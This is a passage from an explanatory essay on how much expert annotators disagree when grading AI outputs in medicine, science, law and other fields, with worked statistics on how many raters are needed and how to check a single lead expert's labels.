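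For the other factors, the evidence that outlook explains the scores is weaker. Each outlook was held by only one psychiatrist, so the data can't distinguish the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits. The psychiatrists explained their scores after they had finished rating, and the researchers analysed the interviews specifically to account for the patterns in those scores. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how consistent each psychiatrist's scoring was. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and the lack of repeat ratings, and present the study as proof that such disagreement exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

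The eight factors also aren't independent of each other. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that the psychiatrists were recording one general impression of risk. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries were almost as closely correlated, at 0.901.

### Which responses divided the psychiatrists most?

Jafari and colleagues state that suicide and self-harm responses produced more disagreement than any other category. Their own table puts hallucinations first. It uses the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three scores from their mean:

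| What the response might do | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Support self-harm | 0.566 |
| Collude with delusions | 0.564 |
| Punish ADHD behaviour (the lowest of the ten) | 0.461 |

Hallucinations rank above suicidal thoughts by far too little to matter, and the whole range is fairly narrow. The deviation is 0.44 if two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third gives a 5, and 0.67 if they give 3, 4 and 5. The typical spread for every category lies between these two values. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was 0.137 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256.

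The individual responses give stronger reason for concern about suicide and self-harm. These two categories accounted for a fifth of the dataset but seven of the ten most disputed responses, including the top six. Overall, the psychiatrists appear to have disagreed somewhat more about suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about ADHD. A project that hires one psychiatrist would therefore rely more on that person's individual judgement in the areas where mistakes are most dangerous.

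### 186 physicians and yes/no questions

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions. To check its grading, physicians read a conversation, an AI response and one criterion, and recorded whether the response met that criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes/no judgements from 186 physicians. They covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. Nearly all cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

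Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the labels came from. Their model treats each label as a sum:

label = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

Differences in how readily each physician says yes in general (the physician effect) accounted for 2.4% of the variance. Differences in how often responses meet each criterion (the criterion effect) accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual variance, which Borgohain and Mariathas interpret as disagreement about particular cases, a combination of what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call pattern noise and occasion noise.

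But the model has no term for the case itself. Suppose two physicians agree that one response tells the user to call an ambulance and that another doesn't. The difference between the two responses still ends up in the residual. The 81.8% therefore combines disagreement between physicians with real differences between responses.

The published figures are enough to separate the two approximately. Write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If two physicians disagree, the squared difference between their labels is 1, and if they agree it is 0. Borgohain and Mariathas report that a pair of physicians disagrees about 22% of the time on average, so the average squared difference within a case is 0.22. For any two independent draws from the same source, the average squared difference is twice the variance:

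variance within a case = 0.22 / 2 = 0.11

The total variance of the labels is 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore makes up about 61% of it, and the remaining 39% or so comes from differences between cases on which physicians tend to agree. Taking out the physician and criterion effects gives a fuller breakdown:

| Source of variation | Published model | With agreement and disagreement separated |
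|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Differences between criteria | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between responses on the same criterion | part of the 81.8% | about 23% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | part of the 81.8% | about 59% |

These rough estimates make the two medical studies easier to compare. For a single criterion, differences between responses contribute about 0.04 to the variance and disagreement contributes 0.11. The reliability of one physician's label is therefore roughly 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.11), or a little under 0.3. This is close to the reliability of the psychiatrists' best factors, so a single HealthBench label is not much more dependable than a single psychiatrist's score. The studies differ in how much of the disagreement one can trace to the individual rater.

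Borgohain and Mariathas miss this similarity when they compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 from a study in which clinicians used rating scales. The 0.43 is the share of variation on which clinicians agreed, while the 2.4% is the share due to some physicians being more lenient than others. The HealthBench figure comparable to the 0.43 is the 39%.

### Missing information and medical ambiguity

General leniency explains little of the disagreement, so something about the cases must divide physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas tested several explanations with little success. Physicians disagreed at similar rates across 26 medical specialties. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A statistical model that represented the full text of each case as numbers could not predict which cases physicians would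 disagree about.

They did find a clear difference on 8,526 cases for which a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the user's question. Some questions were ambiguously worded or left out information that the user could have supplied. Others were clear but had no settled medical answer.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
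|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. They are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 when context is missing, about two and a half times as high as when there is no uncertainty (0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15).

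Physicians disagree no more when medicine has no settled answer than when it has one. They were asked whether a response met a criterion, and they can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they would treat the patient differently. Agreement is harder when context is missing, because each physician has to imagine the missing details. Rater B in the psychiatric study described the same problem: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

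The criteria may explain part of this difference, if questions with missing context more often came with criteria about seeking context. Across all of HealthBench, physicians disagreed most on those criteria (30.0%) and least on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%). By an approximate measure, the type of uncertainty accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context to every question would probably not resolve most disputes.

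Much of the rest could be the physicians' own inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same breast biopsies repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. If the HealthBench physicians were similarly inconsistent, a good deal of their apparent disagreement with each other would come from individual physicians judging the same case differently at different times.

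### Why outlook matters more in one study than in the other

A five-point scale lets each rater set a personal standard. If Rater C thinks that a good response must include an explicit disclaimer, Rater C can give nearly every response a 2. A HealthBench criterion is narrower and allows only yes or no. If the criterion had been "the response states that it is not a professional", Raters A and C would probably have given the same answer almost every time, however important they thought the disclaimer was. The people who write and weight the criteria would already have decided how much it matters.

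A yes/no format can also hide differences or exaggerate them. In the alpha example, one rater scored the four responses 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the other scored them 2, 2, 3 and 3. If the yes/no criterion is equivalent to "at least a 2", both raters say yes to every response. If it is equivalent to "at least a 4", they disagree on every response.

The number of raters also matters, because one person with an unusual standard supplies a third of the labels in a panel of three but barely affects the total among 186 physicians. The 2.4% describes the whole group, so a few physicians' labels could still differ greatly from everyone else's.

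Even a 2.4% share of the variance can matter for a project that relies on a single physician. A variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.066. With an average pass rate of 76%, a physician one standard deviation stricter than average would pass about 69% of cases, and one who was more lenient by the same amount would pass about 82%.

Finally, the physician effect measures only general leniency, and an outlook can make someone, such as Rater C, strict on some criteria and lenient on others. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each physician's standard on each criterion, it accounted for about half of what had been the criterion effect, which would be roughly 8% of the total variance. In both studies, raters differed more in what they were strict about than in how strict they were overall, so the studies are closer on this point than their main figures suggest.

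### Scientists judging scientific criticism

Experts might find it unusually hard to agree in medicine, since a good answer depends on a patient the rater has never met. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests agreement in the natural sciences, where the rater has the whole paper at hand. In the study, 45 scientists judged individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, two scientists working in the relevant field judged the same criticisms independently, with written guidelines but no calibration session.

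| Question | Criticisms judged by both | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? (yes or no) | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 |
| Does it have enough evidence? (yes or no) | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 |

Kappa is low partly because the scientists accepted most criticisms as correct. Kim and colleagues therefore prefer a measure less sensitive to rare labels. It gives 0.82 for correctness, and they conclude that scientists largely agree on whether a criticism is correct.

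The counts suggest that both scientists rejected only about a fifth of the criticisms that at least one of them rejected. Scientists rated significance only after accepting a criticism as correct, so both must have accepted the 743 in the second row. The agreement rate implies about 779 matching verdicts on correctness, which means both scientists rejected about 36 criticisms and they disagreed on another 129. If a developer used one scientist's labels to teach an AI reviewer which criticisms to avoid, a second scientist would have disputed most of the negative examples.

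The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. The scientists had to mark a criticism "not correct" if they had any slight doubt about it, and people differ in what they count as slight. Some labels may also combine two different complaints, because a criticism had to be both correct and clearly stated.

The scientists disagreed more often about significance. When both had accepted a criticism, they chose the same significance level only 59.9% of the time. Overall, two scientists gave the same verdict on both correctness and significance for about 53% of the 908 criticisms. In one respect, this is weaker evidence of disagreement than the psychiatrists' result, because the scientists had no chance to align their standards beforehand. Calibration might have raised the figure, but 90 minutes of it did not bring the psychiatrists to acceptable agreement.

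Experts find it no easier to agree on whole papers. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers in 2014 (25.9%) and on 203 of 882 in 2021 (23.0%). Both committees rejected most papers, so disagreement was concentrated among the acceptances. In each experiment, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These decisions combined several reviews and a discussion, so a single reviewer's verdict would presumably be less stable.

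Huang also used public review scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another AI conference, would have disagreed 20–25% of the time from 2017 to 2025. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because when Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the comparable experimental figure was 26.6%.

### Whole judgements and narrow ones

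Studies of professional work outside research suggest that experts agree more when the question is narrower. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real tasks in many occupations, experienced professionals compared an AI system's finished work with a human expert's and chose the better one or declared a tie. They agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one declared a tie and the other chose a winner. Two people choosing at random, without ties, would agree 50% of the time.

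In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) also had experts grade finished professional work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering reports. But their rubrics averaged 71 criteria per task and split the judgement into pass/fail checks that stated the expected value or property. Three experts independently graded work from 50 tasks and agreed on 99.8% of the checks they compared. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison with *GDPval* is only suggestive, though a gap of 29 percentage points is hard to attribute to the choice of tasks alone.

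Legal experts also disagree. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), groups of three legal experts scored how well a system's technical documentation complied with AI regulation. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651, and one excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. In *BenGER* (2026), blind graders' highest and lowest scores for the same German legal answer differed by an average of 23.9 raw points. Two lawyers reached a higher alpha of 0.87 in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025). Their rubric divided each case into separate legal issues, and they judged whether an answer covered each issue correctly.

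*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tests this more directly. Legal experts judged answers both on a five-point scale and by labelling each small piece of information in them. Agreement on correctness was 11% higher with the piece-by-piece method, a far smaller gain than the contrast between *GDPval* and Singh and colleagues would suggest. Dividing up an answer makes it clearer what the experts are judging, but they still have to decide for themselves whether each piece is right.

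The experts who graded for Singh and colleagues had much less to decide, because another expert had already solved each task and listed what a correct answer must contain. A second professional with the same kind of job had reviewed the task, but the 99.8% figure mostly measures how consistently people can check work against those requirements, not whether the requirements are right.

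## How much does each further rater add, and when is one enough?

A second expert roughly doubles the cost of labelling, so a project team needs a rough idea of how much the extra labels will help. Because averaging doesn't remove errors that experts share, a further rater helps most when their mistakes are largely unrelated to those of the existing raters.

### The effective number of raters

Suppose k raters score the same items. Each rater's error has variance σ² and averages zero over many items, and any two raters' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, the raters always make the same mistake. The variance of the k errors added together contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of raters:

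variance of the sum = kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²

The average is the sum divided by k, so its variance is this figure divided by k²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n fully independent raters would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would carry as much information as the actual panel:

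effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Actual raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The effective number of raters can't exceed 1/r, however large the panel. Panels can come close to this limit in practice. Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine AI models was worth only about two independent votes. The formula also leaves out any error that every rater makes on every item, because a constant error has no variance.

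The same formula gives the value of each further rater. The variance of the average equals rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/k, and only the second term shrinks as raters are added. Going from one rater to two removes half of that term. The third rater removes another sixth of the original amount, the fourth a twelfth, and the tenth only a ninetieth. A second rater also makes disagreement visible, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

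Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured these diminishing returns on real labels. They used three collections of conversations in which three annotators had labelled the emotion in each turn. They hid one annotator's label and predicted it from the other two, which they revealed one at a time. In one collection, the first revealed label multiplied the predicted probability of the hidden label by about 1.8, and the second raised it by a further 25%. On a logarithmic scale, the second label added between 32% and 38% as much as the first in all three collections. The target was another annotator's opinion, though, so a label also counted as informative if it only repeated that annotator's mistake.

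### Majority votes and shared failures

The usual way to combine yes/no labels is a majority vote. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that raters are equally accurate, that each is right more than half the time but not always, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered panel is right more often than a single rater, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each rater is instead right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the panel grows.

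With three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Now suppose that all three raters are always wrong on the same 10% of cases. To be right on 80% of all cases, each must be right on 0.8/0.9 = 88.9% of the remaining cases. If their errors on those cases are independent, the majority is right on 96.6% of them, which is 0.9 × 0.966 = 86.9% of all cases.

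| Raters, each 80% accurate | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, same blind spot on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | just under 90% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

With three raters, the blind spot lowers accuracy by less than three percentage points, so a small panel seems to work nearly as well as the theorem predicts. But a panel with the blind spot has almost reached its maximum accuracy at five raters. Two independent raters give the same label on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while two raters who share the blind spot do so on 82%, because they always give the same wrong label on cases in the blind spot. A developer who used agreement to choose between the two panels would therefore pick the less accurate one.

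Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that majority voting has no benefit in the extreme case where all raters are right on some items and all are wrong on the rest. It can even reduce accuracy on some questions. If a question misleads most experts, so that each has only a 40% chance of answering correctly, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

### Reliability counts shared errors as agreement

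For numerical scores, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable a panel's average will be from the reliability of one rater:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Here ICC means the single-rater version. For the three psychiatrists who scored chatbot responses, the pooled figure was 0.269. With three raters, this becomes 0.807 / 1.538 = 0.525. To find out how many raters would reach a target, rearrange the formula:

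raters needed = target × (1 − ICC) / (ICC × (1 − target))

A target of 0.75 gives 8.2, so a project would need nine psychiatrists. A target of 0.9 would take 25. These figures assume that new psychiatrists would agree with the others about as well as the first three agreed among themselves, and three people are too few to estimate that well. The number also depends heavily on the quality being graded. Active listening, which had the best agreement, would need eight psychiatrists, but boundaries and disclaimers would need 32. Hiring that many to grade one quality would make little sense when a clearer rubric might resolve much of the disagreement.

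The Spearman-Brown formula resembles the one for the effective number of raters, but it uses the correlation between raters' scores rather than between their errors. Correlated errors are harmful, whereas correlated scores seem good because competent raters should all score a good response highly. But scores can also agree because the raters make the same mistake.

Suppose the variance of psychiatrists' scores has three parts. Real differences in quality contribute 2, a shared taste for warm wording that does nothing for patients contributes 1, and differences between individual psychiatrists contribute 7. The single-rater ICC is (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3, close to the figure in the real study. Averaging nine raters cuts the individual part from 7 to 0.78, so reliability rises to 3/3.78 = 0.79. But only 2/3.78, or 53%, of the variation in the average reflects quality. As more raters are added, reliability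 would approach 1, but the share due to quality would never exceed two thirds.

More raters improved the label here, since quality would have explained only 20% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's scores. But a developer who looked only at the reliability figure would greatly overestimate how good the label had become. High reliability means that another panel from the same profession would probably give similar averages. That can guarantee very little, since the two panels that graded news summaries were both reliable but their averages were almost unrelated.

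### More items or more raters per item?

With a budget of 3,000 labels, a developer can label 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is better for finding out which of two models gives more correct yes/no answers, if the budget is large enough. They also compared the options numerically for nearly five billion combinations of settings, and one label per item was consistently better.

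A rough calculation shows why, when comparing two models, labelling more items once is better than labelling fewer items three times. Suppose that one model's true accuracy is higher than the other's by a margin ε, and that labels are correct with probability q. Wrong labels shrink the better model's expected lead on the test to (2q − 1)ε, which is 0.6ε if labels are 80% accurate. A majority of three raters raises label accuracy to 89.6% and the lead to 0.792ε, which is 1.32 times as large. With single labels, the same budget covers three times as many items, which reduces the random error in the measured lead by a factor of about √3 = 1.73. The larger test helps more at any rater accuracy better than chance, because the gain from using three raters never exceeds a factor of 1.5.

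One label per item is different from one rater for the whole project. Dorner and Hardt assume that each label comes from a rater drawn at random from a large population, and that for every item, this rater is more likely to be right than wrong. A single expert with a blind spot breaks both conditions. In the earlier treatment-plan example, 100 plans contain the drug interaction that the expert misses, and on all of them a model that recognises the interaction loses to one that copies the expert. If each plan had instead gone to a random physician, and 60% of physicians knew about the interaction, the better model would have won on about 60 of the 100. The same number of labels would then probably have identified the better model.

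Dorner and Hardt list some exceptions. Single labels may be the wrong choice when unlabelled items are expensive, or when label errors are more common on items that the better model gets right, as in the drug example. Several labels per item can also be better if the developer needs to know how accurate a model is, not just which model is more accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time and the labels are right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the model will appear to be right only 74% of the time. Majority labels from three raters would raise that figure to 82%, still below the true 90%.

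In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, with three translators judging each of the 181 documents in each language. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured stability by how often a repeat study preserved every significant difference between systems.

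The data also show that experts who disagree about single items can agree about systems. For pairs of English-Chinese translators, the average rank correlation was only 0.29 when they ranked the systems on one document, but 0.85 when they used all the documents they had both judged. A correlation of 0.85 means that they put about 92% of the pairs of systems in the same order. Much of their disagreement must have averaged out across documents, so one of these translators would often have been an adequate substitute for another for ranking systems.

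Giving every system's version of a document to the same translator made the English-German rankings roughly twice as stable as assigning versions freely. A strict translator then marks down all the systems alike, so the strictness cancels out. Riley and colleagues caution that a stable ranking may still differ from the true one. That would happen if all the translators disliked the same legitimate style.

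For training data too, labelling more items once can work better than labelling fewer items several times. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, trained three models on four language tasks with a budget of 12,000 labels. Models trained on 12,000 items with one label each always did better than models trained on 4,000 items with three labels each. They also tried labelling 10,000 items once and using the remaining 2,000 labels on the 1,000 items that looked most likely to be wrong. The best version of this did slightly better than single labels on average in two tasks, detecting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It chose the items to relabel by looking for labels that a model trained on the data had trouble fitting. This is a sensible way to catch random slips, but it is unlikely to find an expert's blind spot, because the model will have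 learned to copy it. However, in an experiment with artificial errors in labels for handwritten digits, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that relabelling old examples became increasingly important as the error rate rose.

### When many raters per item pay off

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. They favour more raters when the developer wants to capture the range of opinion, and more items when the aim is to match the majority's answer.

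Suppose 60% of people find one comment toxic and 90% find another toxic. The majority label is "toxic" for both, and a few raters will usually find it. Distinguishing the 60% comment from the 90% one takes more raters. The standard error of an estimated 60% share is 22 percentage points with five raters and about 5 with 100.

The figures come from simulations that Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted to real sets of labels. For each item, the simulator sets the share of people who would choose each answer. The human raters and a good model draw their answers from those shares, while a worse model draws from shares that the simulator has randomly disturbed. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of labels that would reliably reveal the difference between the models. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework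 for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, list the results for a fairly large disturbance of 30%, with the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget:

| Data | Matching the majority's answer | Matching the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
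| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 labels, 1 per item | 250 labels, 40 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 labels, 100 per item | 250 labels, 240 per item |

One or two raters per item were best for finding the majority's answer in four of the five sets, which fits Dorner and Hardt's result. Dozens or hundreds per item were best for measuring the spread of answers.

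The largest numbers of raters shouldn't be taken as practical advice. In the last row, 250 labels at 240 per item cover a single tweet, and for the toxicity data, 1,000 labels at 120 per item cover eight comments. Tests this small work in the simulation because it disturbs the worse model to the same degree on every item. A real model may be excellent on most cases and dangerous on a few, and an eight-item test would almost certainly miss them.

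*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures based on numerical ratings. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 per item could make results more repeatable. But the study ignored who gave each rating, as did the simulations behind Korn and Welty's advice. These simulations therefore don't include raters with lasting slants, such as being strict on every item.

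Real raters usually judge many items, and their habits affect all of their ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore repeated the exercise with real ratings and tracked which rater gave each one. In the toxicity data, the same people had judged all 20 comments in a batch. When the researchers kept these batches together, the number of labels needed to tell the models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations, which all 123 raters had judged, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of how well a model matched the spread of answers.

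The effective-number formula helps to explain the larger budgets, because it also applies to labels that one rater gives to different items. If a rater's lasting habit creates a correlation of 0.1 between the errors in those labels, 20 labels count as only 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 6.9 independent ones for estimating a system's average score, and 1,000 labels count as about ten. This loss matters when a developer wants to know what share of outputs is acceptable, but much less when the developer is comparing two systems.

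The number of labels needed also depends on how much the models differ. Korn and Welty's figure of around 1,000 labels holds for certain measures and large differences. When Pandita and colleagues tracked the individual raters of the chatbot conversations, 5,000 labels were enough to detect, using accuracy as the measure, that 30% of a model's answers had been altered. When 20% had been altered, even 50,000 labels were not enough.

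The studies disagree less than their headline advice suggests, because they are estimating different things:

| Study | What the labels are for | Best use of the budget | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorner and Hardt | Choosing the better of two models | One label per item | Independent, and each label more likely right than wrong |
| Riley and colleagues | A repeatable ranking of systems | One expert per document, for all systems | Real experts with lasting habits, but no check against the truth |
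| Korn and Welty | Matching the majority's answer, or the spread of answers | More items for the majority, more raters for the spread | Independent, with no lasting slants |
| Pandita and colleagues (2026) | The same two aims | Larger budgets, and often more raters | Lasting slants that differ between raters |

None of these studies allows for an error that most of the raters share. Dorner and Hardt assume it doesn't occur, the simulations treat the raters' collective answer as correct by definition, and Riley and colleagues test only whether results repeat. The studies can therefore help a developer divide a budget among raters from a trustworthy pool, but they can't show that a particular expert is trustworthy. Most of the simulations also use judgments of offensiveness or safety by members of the public, and for those questions the developer may want to know how opinion is spread. For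 a factual question, such as whether a drug dose is lethal, the share of physicians who think so is useful mainly as evidence about the dose.

### The case for a single expert

The main argument for relying on one person is practical. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), part of a guide to testing products built on language models, recommends that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator". This would be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Others can give their views, but the expert makes the final decision on quality.

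A single expert applies one standard throughout. If the three psychiatrists had divided the chatbot responses among themselves, similar responses missing the same disclaimer could have received a 4 from one and a 2 from another. That difference would have been noise in a reward model's training data, or worse, the model would have learned to predict it from some accidental feature of the responses. With a single expert, the company also doesn't have to wait for a committee to settle each dispute, and everyone knows whom to ask about a new kind of case.

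This is good advice when the expert is setting a standard that the company is entitled to choose. One example, at least in part, is whether a chatbot should remind users in every reply that it is not a professional. Several answers may be defensible, and a product that consistently follows one may serve people better than a product that switches between them. Where the expert differs from other professionals on such a question, the difference shouldn't count as an error.

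The advice to rely on one expert is weaker on questions with a right answer. A lawyer who misreads a statute will repeat the error consistently, and the lawyer's authority over the project makes others less likely to object. hamel.dev counts it as an advantage that a single expert eliminates conflicts between annotators, but such a conflict may be a developer's only warning of a factual error. The advice is also based on practical experience, with no data on how often a lone expert is wrong.

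hamel.dev makes exceptions for larger organisations and for those that work across several domains, such as a multinational company with users in different cultures. These may need several annotators and should measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa. Even in larger companies, though, hamel.dev considers one expert often enough. If a project seems to need five experts to judge a single interaction, its scope may be too broad. That is a useful warning for a company that can narrow its product. It doesn't help much with a task that is difficult for everyone, such as judging a reply to a suicidal user, where a narrower product would still face the same disagreement.

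A company's size and number of domains are also only rough guides to the risk. A two-person company that gives advice on drug doses needs a second opinion more than a large company choosing a tone for its customer service replies. One expert is enough when other evidence can quickly expose a mistake, when the decision is a matter of house style, or when the labels are used only to compare systems and the expert's slant affects every system equally. None of these conditions is easy to confirm from that expert's labels alone.

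### One lead expert and a blind overlap sample

A project can keep most of the advantages of a single expert and still check for that person's errors. The lead expert labels everything and is responsible for the rubric. One or more other experts label a random sample of the same items without seeing the lead's labels. Dorner and Hardt suggest something similar for new test sets. They propose collecting several labels per item on a small sample first, using them to improve the instructions and the choice of raters, and then collecting one label per item at scale.

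The sample has to be random because a lead expert who chooses which items to share will tend to pick the ones that seem doubtful. The other experts must work blind because seeing an earlier score tends to pull a rater towards it.

The size of the sample depends on how rare an error the project wants to find. If the lead expert is wrong on a share p of all items, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must be no more than 0.05:

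n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With an error rate of 5%, n is 59. A second expert will catch only a share c of the errors, so p in the formula becomes p × c.

| Lead expert's error rate | Sample if the second expert catches every error | Sample if the second expert catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

Dividing 3 by the error rate gives roughly the sample size needed. But if the second expert shares the lead expert's blind spot, they will miss the same errors however large the sample is. A second expert with different training or from a different institution may be more useful than a close colleague of the lead, even if the colleague is slightly more accurate.

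These are minimum sample sizes for including one detectable error, and they assume that someone can recognise it as an error. In practice, it will be mixed in with ordinary disagreements. Pairs of physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases, so in a sample of 59 a developer should expect around 13 disagreements even if the lead expert has no unusual weakness, and someone has to look into the reasons for each one.

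To judge whether the lead disagrees with colleagues unusually often, the project needs a normal rate for comparison. It can get one by having two other experts label the whole sample and measuring how often they disagree with each other. Estimating a rate of about 22.5% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.225 × 0.775 / 0.05² = 268 items

If the lead disagreed with each of the other two raters on 35% of these items, while those two disagreed with each other on 20%, that would be strong evidence that the lead judges differently. It would not prove that the lead is wrong, since one specialist may know something that two generalists don't.

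An overall sample can also miss a weakness in a rare kind of case. Suppose a project handles five kinds of case, and the lead is wrong on 20% of one kind that makes up only 5% of the total. This weakness causes errors in 1% of all cases, so a simple random sample needs 299 items to have a 95% chance of including one. If the project draws a separate random sample from each kind, 14 items of the rare kind give the same chance, and sampling 14 of every kind takes 70 items in total. This works only if the project has guessed roughly which kinds to separate, so a modest random sample from the whole set is still worth having for weaknesses that nobody thought of.

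Checking the lead expert's labels adds little work to a large project. If the lead expert labels 10,000 items and two others each label 299, the total number of labels rises by 6%. At five minutes an item, each additional expert needs about 25 hours. For a project with only 300 items, the same check would triple the work, so the project may have to use a smaller sample, which can find only common errors. If the labels guide training, the project also needs new overlap samples as the model changes, because an expert who judged the model's early outputs well may consistently miss errors in the kinds it produces later.

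## Which differences between raters matter?

A second expert can expose the lead expert's errors only by judging some of the same cases differently. The differences that are easiest to recruit for, such as job title, age or nationality, may not lead experts to make different errors.

### When disagreement cancels error

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much a group gains from disagreement. They were studying groups of neural networks that estimate the same number, but their equation holds for any set of estimates:

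squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the estimates and their average. In *Diversity Bonuses*, a talk about why varied teams do well at difficult tasks, Page (2016) shortens the equation to crowd error = average error − diversity.

Suppose three experts score a research plan that deserves 60:

| Expert | Score | Squared error | Squared distance from the panel's average |
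|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | 121 |
| B | 55 | 25 | 36 |
| C | 78 | 324 | 289 |
| Average | 61 | 149.67 | 148.67 |

The panel's average of 61 is off by one point, so its squared error is 1, which equals 149.67 − 148.67. The equation holds because each expert's error is their distance from the panel's average plus the panel's error. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the experts' distances from their average add up to zero.

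C's large overestimate is useful here because it offsets two underestimates. But the equation is pure algebra and holds for bad panels too:

| Scores (the plan deserves 60) | Average individual squared error | Spread | Panel's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 55, 78 | 149.67 | 148.67 | 1 |
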